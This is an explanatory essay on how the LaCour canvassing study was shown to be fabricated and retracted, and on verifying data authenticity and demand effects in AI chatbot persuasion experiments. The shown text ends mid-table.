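The next four irregularities appeared in the follow-up surveys. For most of these tests, Broockman and colleagues used the second study's control group of 1,203 people. Canvassers were not meant to visit this group, so any change in its ratings should have been ordinary fluctuation.

Real people answer feeling thermometers inconsistently. Someone with a settled opinion might choose 70 in March and 80 in April because nothing about the scale makes 70 the right number. But in the fabricated study, the control group's baseline ratings correlated at 0.97, 0.96 and 0.97 with its ratings in the three follow-ups. Even the index of several questions in the abortion canvassing study reached only 0.9.

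The first study's correlation was even higher, at 0.998, but the reason could have been innocent. According to an early version of the article, the slider in the second survey started at each person's previous answer, so respondents might have left it there. Broockman and colleagues therefore excluded the first study from this part of the analysis.

The small changes that did occur were too regular. They followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which small changes are common and large ones increasingly rare. In a large survey, a few people's answers usually change a lot because they misread the question, drag the slider the wrong way or change their minds completely. None of the 3,160 follow-up answers differed from the person's baseline answer by much more than a bell curve would predict.

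The fifth irregularity was in the numbers people chose. Respondents tend to cluster at certain values, especially 50. The control group did so at baseline and then stopped:

| Survey | Answers | Exactly 50 | Exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,203 | 231 | 1 |
| Second survey | 1,039 | 34 | 38 |
| Third survey | 1,055 | 23 | 38 |
| Fourth survey | 1,066 | 20 | 45 |

Adding random noise to the baseline would produce both changes. A person at 50 who receives a random change of +6 moves to 56, so the cluster at 50 spreads out. A person at 4 who receives −9 would fall to −5, which is off the scale. If the program replaces negative numbers with 0, a new cluster forms at 0. The 38 people who answered 0 in the third survey had all started near the bottom of the scale.

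This cutoff had misled Broockman months earlier. He had tested whether the changes followed a normal distribution and found that they did not. But he had not allowed for the answers piled up at the ends of the scale, which distort the bell curve even if the underlying noise is normal. He later thought a collaborator might have caught the mistake if Broockman had felt free to discuss his suspicions openly.

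A new survey format could also have broken up the cluster at 50, for instance if people could no longer leave a slider at its starting point. If the follow-ups shared a new format, their answers should have had something in common that the baseline lacked. Broockman and colleagues tested this and found that, given a person's baseline answer, the second survey did not improve predictions of the third.

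This test is easiest to understand for the people who began at exactly 50. Some of them presumably felt slightly warm toward gay people and others slightly cool. Once they stopped choosing 50, the first group should have tended to answer above it each time and the second group below it. Instead, their later answers were unrelated to one another, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.01.

The correlations between surveys fit the same explanation. If each follow-up is the baseline plus its own independent noise, the correlation between two follow-ups should be close to the product of their correlations with the baseline. For the second and third surveys, the product is 0.972 × 0.959, or 0.932, and the actual correlation was 0.931. When real opinions drift, surveys close together in time usually correlate more strongly with each other than with a much earlier one.

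The seventh irregularity came from Green's suggestions. Imai's analysis of the New Haven calls showed that people whom a campaign reaches tend to differ from those it misses. In LaCour's first study, voters who spoke to a canvasser had an average baseline rating of 59.9, compared with 58.4 for those with no contact. In the second, the figures were 58.1 and 58.9. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Broockman and colleagues acknowledged that contact is not always related to opinions, so the lack of a clear difference would mean little by itself. But it is what one would expect if someone had labeled rows of invented data "contacted."

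### Rebuilding the data in a few lines of code

Last, Broockman and colleagues tried to manufacture the data themselves, using three lines of code. They took the CCAP ratings, with blanks set to 50, and added a random number to each from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8.4. They then rounded the results and set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 100 to 100.

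The simulated ratings were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's answers in the third survey (D = 0.033, p = 0.22). The procedure also accounts for their stability. The baseline ratings had a standard deviation of about 28.5 points, so adding noise of 8.4 should give a correlation of roughly

28.5 ÷ √(28.5² + 8.4²) = 0.96,

which is the correlation in LaCour's data. Broockman and colleagues presumably chose 8.4 to fit the third survey, so the agreement on this number is not remarkable. But adjusting the amount of noise could not by itself make the baseline match a national survey or the later answers of people who began at 50 unrelated to one another.

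They wrote that no single irregularity was conclusive. The eight are also not independent, since copying a survey and adding noise would produce most of them. The case is strong because this one procedure explains most of the irregularities, while each innocent explanation covers only one or two. A preset slider could explain the stable answers but not the disappearance of the 50s, and a new format could explain that disappearance but not the match with the CCAP.

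Broockman and colleagues did not show how someone might have added the supposed persuasive effects. LaCour and Green had said that the effects varied from canvasser to canvasser, but the posted file did not identify the canvassers, which made it difficult to run similar checks on the voters assigned to treatment.

### Confrontation and retraction

Broockman and Kalla took their findings to Green instead of LaCour because they did not want to give LaCour time to invent an explanation. Green agreed that he would have to retract the article unless LaCour could account for the evidence. He also asked them to publish their report alongside any retraction request.

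On May 18 Lynn Vavreck, LaCour's adviser at UCLA, confronted him. In his letter to *Science*, quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *An Author Of Paper About Changing Minds On Gay Marriage Seeks Retraction* (2015), Green wrote that nobody could trace the data to any source file in Qualtrics, the online survey software LaCour said he had used. LaCour said he had deleted the file by accident. A Qualtrics representative examined the account and found no sign of a deletion. Vavreck then asked for the respondents' contact details so UCLA could check that they had taken part, and LaCour refused.

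Some evidence suggests that Broockman and Kalla were right to be cautious. Anonymous sources told Bartlett that after the confrontation, LaCour obtained logins for two other people's Qualtrics accounts and created survey panels in them, apparently to suggest that the surveys had taken place. He then posted screenshots, but none showed whether or when he had sent the surveys.

Green requested the retraction on May 19, and the critics published their report the same day. By then LaCour's data were no longer available at their original address, but the critics had downloaded them four days earlier and posted their own copy. *Science* issued an expression of concern the next day and retracted the article on May 28, with Green's agreement. In a statement reproduced in iMediaEthics' *Science Retracts Same-Sex Marriage Study* (2015), the journal gave three reasons:

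- LaCour had misrepresented the incentives for taking the survey. The article described cash payments for enrolling, referring friends and relatives, and completing several surveys. His lawyer confirmed that he had made no such payments.
- He had falsely named three organizations as funders.
- He could not produce the original data, so nobody could resolve the concerns about the irregularities.

LaCour had admitted the first two grounds for retraction through his lawyer, so the journal did not have to prove that he had invented the data. McNutt's *Editorial retraction* (2015) ends by stating that LaCour did not agree to the retraction.

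LaCour published a 23-page defense the following day. iMediaEthics reported that he admitted misrepresenting the incentives and funding but said he had destroyed the raw data to protect respondents' privacy. Bartlett points out that the UCLA policy LaCour cited required him to destroy only information that identified people, and that LaCour had earlier told Green the deletion was accidental.

LaCour also attacked the critics for investigating him without his knowledge and for bypassing peer review. According to Retraction Watch, he accused them of using the wrong sampling procedure and the wrong variable, possibly on purpose. Even if they had used the wrong variable, that could affect only the comparisons with the CCAP, because the missing 50s, the unrelated follow-ups and the improbable stability were all in his own file. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, pointed out that his response also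 did not address the survey firm's statement that it had never worked with him.

### Why earlier checks failed

Green was among the most experienced field experimenters in the world, and his name reassured people who might otherwise have doubted the result. But he never saw the original surveys and worked only with the cleaned files that LaCour later posted. In a statement quoted by Retraction Watch, he explained that he had avoided analyzing any primary data because he lacked approval from Columbia's ethics board. He called his failure to verify the original Qualtrics data "a serious mistake". In an interview carried by WRVO (2015), he accepted "quite a bit of blame" and said he had not been suspicious enough.

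Green had asked Alex Coppock, a graduate student at Columbia, for a second opinion. Coppock went through the code and praised the analysis as principled and straightforward. He told Bartlett that Green had the paper vetted more thoroughly than most because the results were so remarkable. Coppock, too, had only the cleaned file, so he could find mistakes in the analysis but could not tell whether anyone had answered the questions.

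Peer review at *Science* did not catch the fraud either. The article described cash payments to encourage people to take part, which made its high response rate, one of the least plausible numbers in the study, easier to believe. LaCour had made no such payments, and *Doubts About Study of Gay Canvassers Rattles the Field* (Carey and Belluck, 2015) reported serious questions about whether he had achieved that rate.

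The study's registration provided no protection either. LaCour's *When Contact Changes Minds* (2015), an entry in the American Economic Association's registry of trials, dates from January 24, 2015, six weeks after the article appeared. It lists the study as completed and includes the article's abstract, with the results. Under "planned number of observations" it gives 9,507 people and 59,207 interviews "with survey attrition", figures nobody could have known in advance. The entry was therefore not a preregistration, which is a dated public record of the hypotheses and planned analyses, made before researchers see the outcomes.

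A second registration may have existed. UNC's reading list *High profile study on attitude change concerning gay marriage* mentions an "advance registration" with EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and governance, but gives no date or details. Even a genuine advance plan would not have exposed the fraud, because it could not show that the interviews later took place, and LaCour could have invented data to fit it.

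Ethics review did not stop him either, because UCLA's review board was deciding whether the research was acceptable, not whether it had happened. The registry entry dates the board's approval to May 7, 2013, before the supposed surveys began, but Bartlett reports that the board reprimanded LaCour for failing to get permission in advance and approved the survey retroactively.

All these checks relied on LaCour's own account or on files he had prepared. Even the Los Angeles LGBT Center, which worked with him for two years, had no independent view of the survey data. Dave Fleischer, who ran its canvassing program, remembered LaCour showing him survey responses arriving live on a laptop. Fleischer later assumed this was another hoax. The study measured nothing, though the center had sent canvassers to talk about recycling and had skipped some homes entirely to create a control group.

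### What exposed the fraud

In 2025 Broockman told Retraction Watch that "the hero here is open data". Finding the eight irregularities required LaCour's file, and identifying the probable source of the baseline required Tesler's. But the posted data were not enough. Broockman had noticed the strange stability months earlier and could not tell whether it was fraud, an unusual survey method or his own misunderstanding.

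The attempted extension in Miami tested whether the reported response rate could be achieved in practice. The poor response there did not prove that LaCour had lied about Los Angeles, but it led Broockman and Kalla to call the survey firm. The firm's answer led them to look for fabrication in the data, and within two days they had found the CCAP match.

The call was also the easiest check, and it needed no statistics. Green, the journal or the LGBT Center could have made it before publication. Someone could also have opened the Qualtrics account. According to Bartlett, a few clicks there would have shown when LaCour sent out the surveys and when people completed them.

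The statistical tests worked well partly because the fabrication was crude. A forger who kept the clusters of answers at 50, added a few outlying answers and made the noise less regular would have passed several of them. Calling the firm would have exposed a more careful forger just as well, unless someone there was helping with the fraud.

### Fraud and sloppiness

Neither Broockman nor Kalla concluded that fraud was social science's main problem. Ten years later, Broockman compared cases like LaCour's to plane crashes, which get far more attention than their share of the harm justifies. He said he would not list fraud among the five biggest reasons academic research is less truthful than it could be. He was more worried about researchers who try different analyses until one gives a publishable result, include data selectively or depart from their plans.

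Kalla said that "the bigger concern in research is sloppiness". He and Broockman check each other's code, and do the same with other collaborators, because they assume anyone can make a mistake. The New Haven phone bank's mix-up of two voter lists was such a mistake, and it was also discovered because someone outside the project examined the data.

Fraud may well be rare, but detected cases are a poor guide to how rare it is. LaCour was caught because he posted his data, chose a source that others could find, and reported a result so striking that two capable researchers tried to build on it. A forger who reported a modest effect on an obscure topic would attract much less scrutiny.

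Broockman and Kalla disagreed about how much research practice had improved. Broockman thought that advocates of open data, adequate sample sizes and plans written in advance had won the argument in psychology, political science and economics. Kalla still saw resistance, especially to advance plans and larger samples, because researchers need publications to keep their jobs. Both thought that people who question published work still suffer for it. Kalla gave the example of Stuart Buck, who had recently been criticized for questioning a study of AI by a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The university later wanted the study withdrawn.

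Green told Retraction Watch that teams rather than single individuals now collect and analyze the data in his joint projects, and that they share and date-stamp research materials. He also said he no longer supervises doctoral students from other universities. His replication files now run from the basic inputs to the final results. Requiring such files would alone have stopped LaCour, who had no original survey files to hand over.

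## Verifying that AI persuasion data are authentic

Software handles each step of an AI persuasion test, so it should be easy to keep the kind of complete record that Green now keeps. The software can log who joined, which group they entered, what the chatbot wrote and how participants answered. A doorstep conversation usually leaves a much less complete record.

Language models also make fabrication easier. LaCour apparently took data from a real survey, which helped expose him. A forger today could ask a language model to invent two thousand voters, each with a life story, believable ratings and a full conversation.

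Concern about fabricated data continued after LaCour. In 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked for the withdrawal of a preprint on AI and research productivity, although that request does not prove that anyone invented data. Broockman told Retraction Watch that such cases should make people more confident in research because they show that somebody catches the problems, but this is true only where outsiders have something to check.

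### The records a test leaves

The best evidence that data are authentic is a record the researchers do not control. LaCour could post screenshots of a survey account but could not get the survey firm to confirm that it had worked for him. An AI persuasion test can leave several kinds of records, some held by outside companies.

| Record | Who holds a copy | What it could confirm | Main weakness |
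|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and payment logs | The recruitment platform | How many accounts took part, and when | The account holder may not have answered personally |
| Survey timestamps | The survey software company and the researchers | When each answer arrived | Researchers can edit the file they export |
| Transcripts | The researchers, and sometimes the company hosting the chat | What the chatbot and the participant wrote | A language model can invent them |
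| Prompts and model version | The researchers | What the chatbot's instructions were | Researchers can publish a prompt they did not use |
| Usage and billing records | The AI provider | How much text the model produced, and when | The other party to the chat may have been a program |

No single record is enough to show that the data are authentic. A forger could produce genuine usage records by having one program chat with another, but would then have no records of payments to participants. Faking both would mean paying thousands of real accounts, which costs about as much as running the study.

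An outsider could check whether a study's data are authentic without knowing anyone's name. With the researchers' permission, a recruitment platform could confirm the study's dates and how many people were paid, and an AI provider could confirm roughly how many requests came from the researchers' account.

### Lin and colleagues' experiments on voters

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) shows how much the public record of a major study includes. Its experiments tested whether a chatbot could change people's preferences between real candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland.

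The researchers recruited 2,306 people for the American experiment in August and September 2024. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained their views on it. Software randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump, and the person and chatbot exchanged three rounds of messages. Every participant talked with a chatbot that argued for a candidate, so the main comparison is between people assigned the pro-Harris chatbot and those assigned the pro-Trump one.

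After the conversation, the two groups differed by about 3 points on the scale. Bailey and Torres (2025) note in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. The share of people who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate also rose, by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

A smaller experiment with 501 people was about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. As a placebo, the control group talked with a chatbot that argued that cats are better than dogs. The effects were much larger, roughly 10 to 23 points depending on people's starting views.

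In 2025 the team ran experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Some participants talked with a chatbot that had the usual instructions, and others with one told not to use facts or evidence. The table shows how far participants moved, on average, toward the chatbot's candidate on the 100-point scale.

| Chatbot's candidate | Usual instructions | No facts or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
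| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Each chatbot moved people toward the candidate it supported, so under the usual instructions the two candidates' groups ended up about 10 points apart in both countries, roughly three times the American gap. In Poland, telling the chatbot not to tailor its arguments to the individual made no significant difference.

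### What outsiders can check

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the team's replies in a file listed under the corresponding author as Rand (2025), *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. In the replies, the team promised to post the numerical data and analysis code publicly and to print the prompts. It would share the conversations and the software that ran the chatbots only on request. Neither list includes records from the recruitment platforms or the AI providers.

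The published prompts helped referees find a problem before the article appeared. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who signed their reports, noticed that the American chatbots were also told to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other side's supporters from voting. The referees objected that a chatbot might therefore try to win someone over to Trump while telling them to stay home. The team added an explanation and acknowledged that the mixed message might have made the American effects smaller. It dropped the instruction to discourage voting from the Canadian experiment.

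Another referee noticed that the "no facts" prompt also banned rationality, critical thinking and reason-based persuasion, and doubted that a chatbot could say anything meaningful under those rules. The team responded by publishing examples. In one, the chatbot compares Carney to a seasoned captain steering through turbulent waters and the economy to a garden. The chatbot had clearly followed its instructions, but they removed reasoned argument along with the facts. The experiment therefore shows that facts and reasoned argument together matter, but not how much of the effect came from facts alone.

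Nai and Vargiu also reviewed the analysis code and reported that it reproduced the main results, although they wanted a specialist to look at the more advanced parts. This check is useful, and many articles never get one. But like Alex Coppock's review of LaCour's code, it started from the researchers' finished data file, so it cannot show that anyone took part in the study.

Lin and colleagues report that 1,169 of the American participants came from Prolific and 1,137 from a similar platform, CloudResearch Connect, between August 22 and September 5, 2024. They also give the number of the ethics protocol at MIT. Each detail is specific enough for the organization concerned to confirm or deny.

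The team also reported that 151 of the 2,457 Americans who completed the opening questions did not finish, and that dropout did not differ detectably between the groups. The main analysis included 65 people who finished but had failed an attention check. Excluding them gave an effect of 2.98 points, which is practically the same. However, the chat platform saved only completed conversations, so nobody can see what the chatbot had written when someone gave up.

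Detailed materials also let readers correct secondhand accounts. A press summary from Nature Asia (2025) states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the study's supplement, the American participants were told beforehand that the AI was neutral and that the study was about how humans and AI interact. They learned about the persuasion in a debriefing. The supplement is the better source because it describes the instructions themselves. The difference matters because people who expect an attempt to persuade them may resist it.

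### Why the conversations are not public

Researchers have reason to withhold transcripts because participants describe their political views, and sometimes their families, health or work, in enough detail that a reader might recognize them. Lin and colleagues had also promised participants confidentiality. Removing identifying details can reduce the risk of recognition, and Nai and Vargiu suggested that publishing even the chatbot's half of a few conversations would help readers.

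But Rand and his coauthors gave the referees a different reason, the risk of misuse. Someone could use the conversations to train a model to be more persuasive. Publishing only the chatbot's messages would not remove this risk, because a propagandist would want those messages most.

The objection has some merit, but less than it first seems to, because anyone can already produce similar conversations with the published prompts. In the Polish experiment, a chatbot told only to persuade did about as well as one given the team's detailed instructions. But an outsider cannot easily produce a record of which conversations changed people's minds, and that record is valuable for training. The team could release the transcripts without the ratings, but then nobody could check whether the ratings belong to those transcripts.

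Withholding the transcripts limits what others can verify. One of the study's main findings is that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made less accurate claims. On a 100-point accuracy scale, they scored about 5 points lower than chatbots supporting their opponents in Canada and 6 points lower in Poland. An AI model assigned these scores, and the researchers validated its fact-checking. Outsiders can read a few examples but cannot take a random sample of the conversations and score it themselves.

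Transcripts are just as important when a study finds no difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages customized to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A reader would want to check that the customized messages really were different before concluding that customization does not work.

As a compromise, Lin and colleagues let researchers request the conversations confidentially, and the team would consider their credentials, their purpose and their commitment to preventing misuse. The weakness is that the team helps decide who can check its work. In their replies to the referees, Lin and colleagues mention sending requests through *Nature*'s editors, which would be better, particularly if the editors held their own copy. A team can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that is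 calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Posting the hash on the day data collection ends would reveal nothing about the conversations but would let researchers check later whether a requested copy matched the original.

### AI programs among the participants

Unlike a canvasser, who can see that a person has answered the door, an online researcher sees only text and clicks, and an AI program can now produce both.

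Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes surveys on its own while posing as a human. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the usual tests for careless or automated answers, including instructions to follow, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths" (questions meant to expose a machine). An attention check such as the one that 65 of Lin and colleagues' participants failed can therefore catch a distracted person but will rarely catch a capable AI.

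Showing that a program can complete a survey does not show that many programs do. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) points out that Westwood's program did not have to get into a recruitment platform and stay there. Platforms such as Prolific track each account's identity, device and past behavior, and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys. A program would have to build a believable history and get past all of these checks. Rothschild and colleagues also distinguish such programs from people who use a chatbot to help write their answers, which is much easier and calls for different countermeasures. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply.

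The best available figures also come from Prolific. Its researchers collected about 4,800 survey responses through 12 companies, and their detection tool flagged fewer than 1% as probably not written by a human. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth service, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in a validation test the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

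The tool made no errors on 124 human surveys, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so the few responses flagged at the 12 companies may all have come from people. Its perfect score on AI surveys is less reassuring, because those surveys came from only five systems, one of them Prolific's own, and a program designed to evade the tool might do better. The flagged responses were mostly inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggested old-fashioned scripted bots. When the researchers had chatbots take the survey, the chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure of quality.

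Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside Prolific can verify these results, because the company has not let external researchers use the tool, and that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer. Rothschild and colleagues similarly complain that Westwood withheld his program's code. Prolific and Westwood may both have good reasons, since publishing the tool or the code would help cheats, but outsiders can't fully test Westwood's warning or Prolific's reassurance.

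How much AI participants distort a persuasion test depends on how they respond to arguments. Random assignment would spread them evenly across groups, so their presence alone would not create a difference. But suppose real people move 3 points and AI participants move 30. If 1% of participants are AI, the measured effect is 3.3 points (0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 30). If 16% are, it is 7.3. AI participants that ignored the chatbot would instead lower the estimate, to 2.5 points at 16%. At the rates Prolific found on most services, the distortion would be small, but on Mechanical Turk it could be larger than the real effect on people.

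People who paste in AI text cause a different problem. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot built its case on what participants had written about their most important issue, so someone who pasted in an AI-written answer would get rebuttals to opinions they might not hold. Autonomous programs probably don't explain the American results, because the data predate Westwood's demonstration by more than a year, but participants could already paste in text from a chatbot.

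Human fraud may still be a larger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Leib Litman, who studies online surveys, found a global industry of people who take surveys for money under false identities. Many apparent bots were people in other countries who knew little English, and some bought and sold Mechanical Turk account numbers on Facebook.

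Researchers can record whether participants type or paste, report how many responses they excluded and why, and choose platforms that verify identities. Recruiting from the voter register, as canvassing researchers do, protects better against invented people because each response belongs to a named voter whom the researchers contacted first. However, that voter could still ask a chatbot to fill in the survey.

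### Models that change or disappear

Anyone with a canvassing script can train new volunteers to use it, but an AI persuasion test may depend on a model that only one company can run. If the company updates the model under the same name or withdraws it, nobody can give new participants the same treatment or check how the original model responds to the published prompt.

Some studies are harder to check than others because they depend on a single model that one company controls. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* depends on an OpenAI model. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, also depends on one, a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4.1. Its prompt contained little more than the question, the participant's answer and an instruction to persuade truthfully. Other researchers could easily reuse it, but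 only while OpenAI offers the model.

Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, are safer in this respect because anyone who keeps a copy can run the same version years later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a British study by Hackenburg and colleagues that compared 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-3. The part of that experiment that used open models will remain repeatable whatever the companies do. But a model run on a researcher's own computer leaves no usage record with an outside company, which can make it harder to prove that the original test took place.

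Lin and colleagues used GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models in Canada, and GPT and DeepSeek models in Poland. They found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the models. This suggests that the result does not depend on one company's product, but testing a different model is not the same as checking the original conversations.

Even with a saved copy of the model, researchers could not fully recreate the team's American experiment. For each reply, one AI program decided whether to search the internet, a second ran any search, and a third wrote the message using the results. The replies therefore drew on the web as it was in late summer 2024, when the campaign news changed daily. The team shares the software connecting the three programs only on request. The unpublished transcripts are the only complete record of what the chatbots told voters in that experiment.

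## Measuring attitudes in a separate, later survey

Even when good records show that a real person rated a policy at 70 out of 100, researchers can't be sure the person meant it. At the end of a deep canvassing conversation, the canvasser asks whether it changed the voter's mind. Some voters say yes because it did, and others because they have just spent ten minutes with a friendly volunteer who clearly hopes they will. The question may help voters think through what they have said, but a campaign that used the answers to measure its success would probably overestimate it.

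A demand effect is a change in participants' answers caused by their guesses about what the researchers hope to find. The risk depends on who asks the question, when they ask it, and whether the respondent connects it with the conversation. A voter can disagree with a university pollster without disappointing anyone. Asking the question weeks later is also more useful to a campaign, because voters may forget the canvasser's arguments by election day. But a delay alone does not make a survey separate, because if the email invitation began by thanking voters for talking to the canvasser, they would know what the sender wanted to hear.

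### The Miami experiment

In December 2014 the Miami-Dade County Commission banned discrimination against transgender people in housing, employment and public accommodations. SAVE, a South Florida LGBT organization, feared a backlash. Together with the Los Angeles LGBT Center, it sent 56 canvassers, 15 of them transgender, to talk to voters. Broockman and Kalla measured the effect with much the same design LaCour had falsely claimed to use.

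Broockman and Kalla wrote to 68,378 registered voters and invited them to take an online survey, described as the first in a series. Fewer than 3% of them, 1,825 people, took it. The researchers randomly assigned 913 of these people to a conversation about transgender people and 912 to a placebo conversation about recycling. People who lived together always got the same topic. Canvassers then knocked on their doors, and 501 people across the two groups answered.

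Broockman and Kalla emailed those 501 people four more surveys. Of these people, 429 replied after three days, 399 after three weeks, 401 after six weeks, and 385 (77%) after three months. The emails presented each survey as a continuation of the first. Voters saw a university-sponsored general opinion survey, with dozens of questions on other subjects and only a few about transgender people. Broockman and Kalla also looked for signs that respondents suspected a connection with the visit and found none. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because people who shade their answers to be polite might also not mention that they had guessed the purpose of the question.

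The conversations made people considerably more accepting of transgender people, as measured by an index of several questions, than conversations about recycling did. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. On the feeling thermometer, the 0-to-100 scale of warmth also used in LaCour's study, the difference was about 10 points. For comparison, Americans' average warmth toward gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

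The difference persisted in every follow-up, including the last at three months. Registered Democrats and Republicans both became more accepting, and transgender and nontransgender canvassers were both effective.

### The missing effect on the law

Broockman and Kalla also asked voters to rate their support for the new law from −3 to +3. The groups' ratings did not differ in the first two follow-ups. The conversation had apparently made people warmer toward transgender people but no more willing to protect them from discrimination.

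Broockman and Kalla suspected the wording of the question about the law. It used the word "transgender," which most of their questions avoided because they feared that many voters knew only derogatory terms for the group. Canvassers had explained the word to the treatment group, but some people in the placebo group might not have known whom the law protected, so any hostility they felt toward transgender people would not have affected their answers.

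Before sending the six-week survey, Broockman and Kalla registered this explanation and added a definition to the question for everyone. Support in the placebo group was lower once people knew what the word meant, and the treatment group was now 0.36 points more supportive than the placebo group.

In the same survey, the researchers tested whether the effect would survive a hostile campaign. They showed each respondent one of three ads that opponents of similar laws had run elsewhere, which relied on stereotypes about transgender people, and then asked the question again. Support fell in both groups, but the treatment group remained 0.40 points ahead. By the three-month survey, support in both groups had returned to its level before the ad, with the treatment group 0.30 points ahead.

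The evidence on support for the law is weaker than the evidence on acceptance. Broockman and Kalla proposed their explanation after two null results, but they registered it in advance, which shows that they did not try several wordings and report the one that worked. For the comparisons after the ad and at three months, they used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, the p-values would be about 0.08 and just over 0.05. The conversations clearly changed how people felt about transgender people and probably made them more supportive of the law.

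### The same question minutes later

Most AI persuasion tests lack the separation between persuasion and measurement that the Miami experiment had. The same researchers supply the chatbot and ask the questions, participants rate the same statement before and after the chat, and the second rating comes within minutes. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on voters, the two ratings were about eight minutes apart.

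Researchers sometimes try to hide the purpose of the chat. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. But someone who has just read several messages in favor of one side can probably tell that the chatbot is meant to persuade them. When the first question reappears, they can probably also tell what the study is about.

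The wording of the second question can also reveal a study's purpose. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) asked people to rate their support for defense spending on an eight-point scale before and after a conversation with one of three chatbots. To limit demand effects, the researchers did not draw attention to how the chatbots framed their arguments. But after the conversation they asked participants "to reassess your opinion on public expenditures", which comes close to asking for a different answer.

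A control group does not remove a demand effect. Suppose a chatbot shifts people's attitudes by 7 points, and they report another 3 points of change to please the researchers. The control group, which chatted about something neutral, doesn't know which answer the researchers want and does not move, so the measured effect is 10 points.

If the researchers instead compare two chatbots that argue for the same position, and people add the same 3 points after talking to either one, the extra points cancel out. An AI persuasion test can therefore be more reliable for telling which of two persuaders is better than for measuring how much either one changes people's minds.

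Asking twice in one session can also hide real change, because participants may remember their first answer and repeat it to appear consistent. The Miami survey reduced both problems by collecting the answers days apart and placing the important questions among unrelated ones.

### How large are demand effects?

If participants mainly want to please, telling them what a chatbot is trying to do should make their reported attitudes shift more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures with 1,500 people, using the most persuasive prompt from the 2025 British study and issues on which that study had found relatively strong effects. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced persuasion. Warnings about political bias also reduced persuasion in an experiment with 2,144 Americans, where the strongest warning reduced it by 28%.

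These results are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but they do not rule the worry out. Participants who see a prominent warning may guess that the researchers hope it will work, and resist the chatbot to please them. The warnings also describe the chatbot's aims, and people may willingly resist a chatbot while still trying to be good research subjects.

Better evidence comes from the second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared eight persuasion strategies. All eight aimed to get participants to sign, so the desired answer should have been about equally obvious each time. Yet the effect on stated support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary), and some strategies had no detectable effect. If people had simply been obliging, they would have raised their ratings after all eight. Each result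 could still include a small demand effect.

Chen and colleagues had a chatbot tell some participants that it was a human and others that it was an AI. People might be more reluctant to disappoint a human, so politeness could have made the "human" version seem more persuasive. But the two versions were about equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.00 on the five-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.018 after five weeks.

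Some researchers infer from other ratings that participants did not notice the influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked with a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgments and with a control chatbot, then rated how likable and convincing each one was. The ratings did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that participants were unaware of the influence. This conclusion does not follow, because a sample of 53 can easily miss a modest difference, and people can find two chatbots equally convincing while knowing what each was designed to do.

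Participants have less chance to guess a study's purpose when a chatbot hides its persuasion over a long period. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot argued against some users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. A large demand effect in the open conversation could explain the gap, but so could a topic that rarely came up or covert arguments that were too brief to persuade anyone. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the larger effect was real.

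### What remains after weeks or months

Follow-up surveys offer the best answer to the worry about demand effects. In their comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects that last months are hard to explain as inattentive answers or attempts to please. Someone who exaggerated their agreement in November has little reason to do so again the following September, and may not remember which side the chatbot was on.

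The table shows how much of the effect remained in four AI studies. It includes results for human persuaders where a study had them, because they faced the same questions.

| Study | Persuader | Time until follow-up | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, two sets of chats | 1 month | – | – | 36% and 42% |
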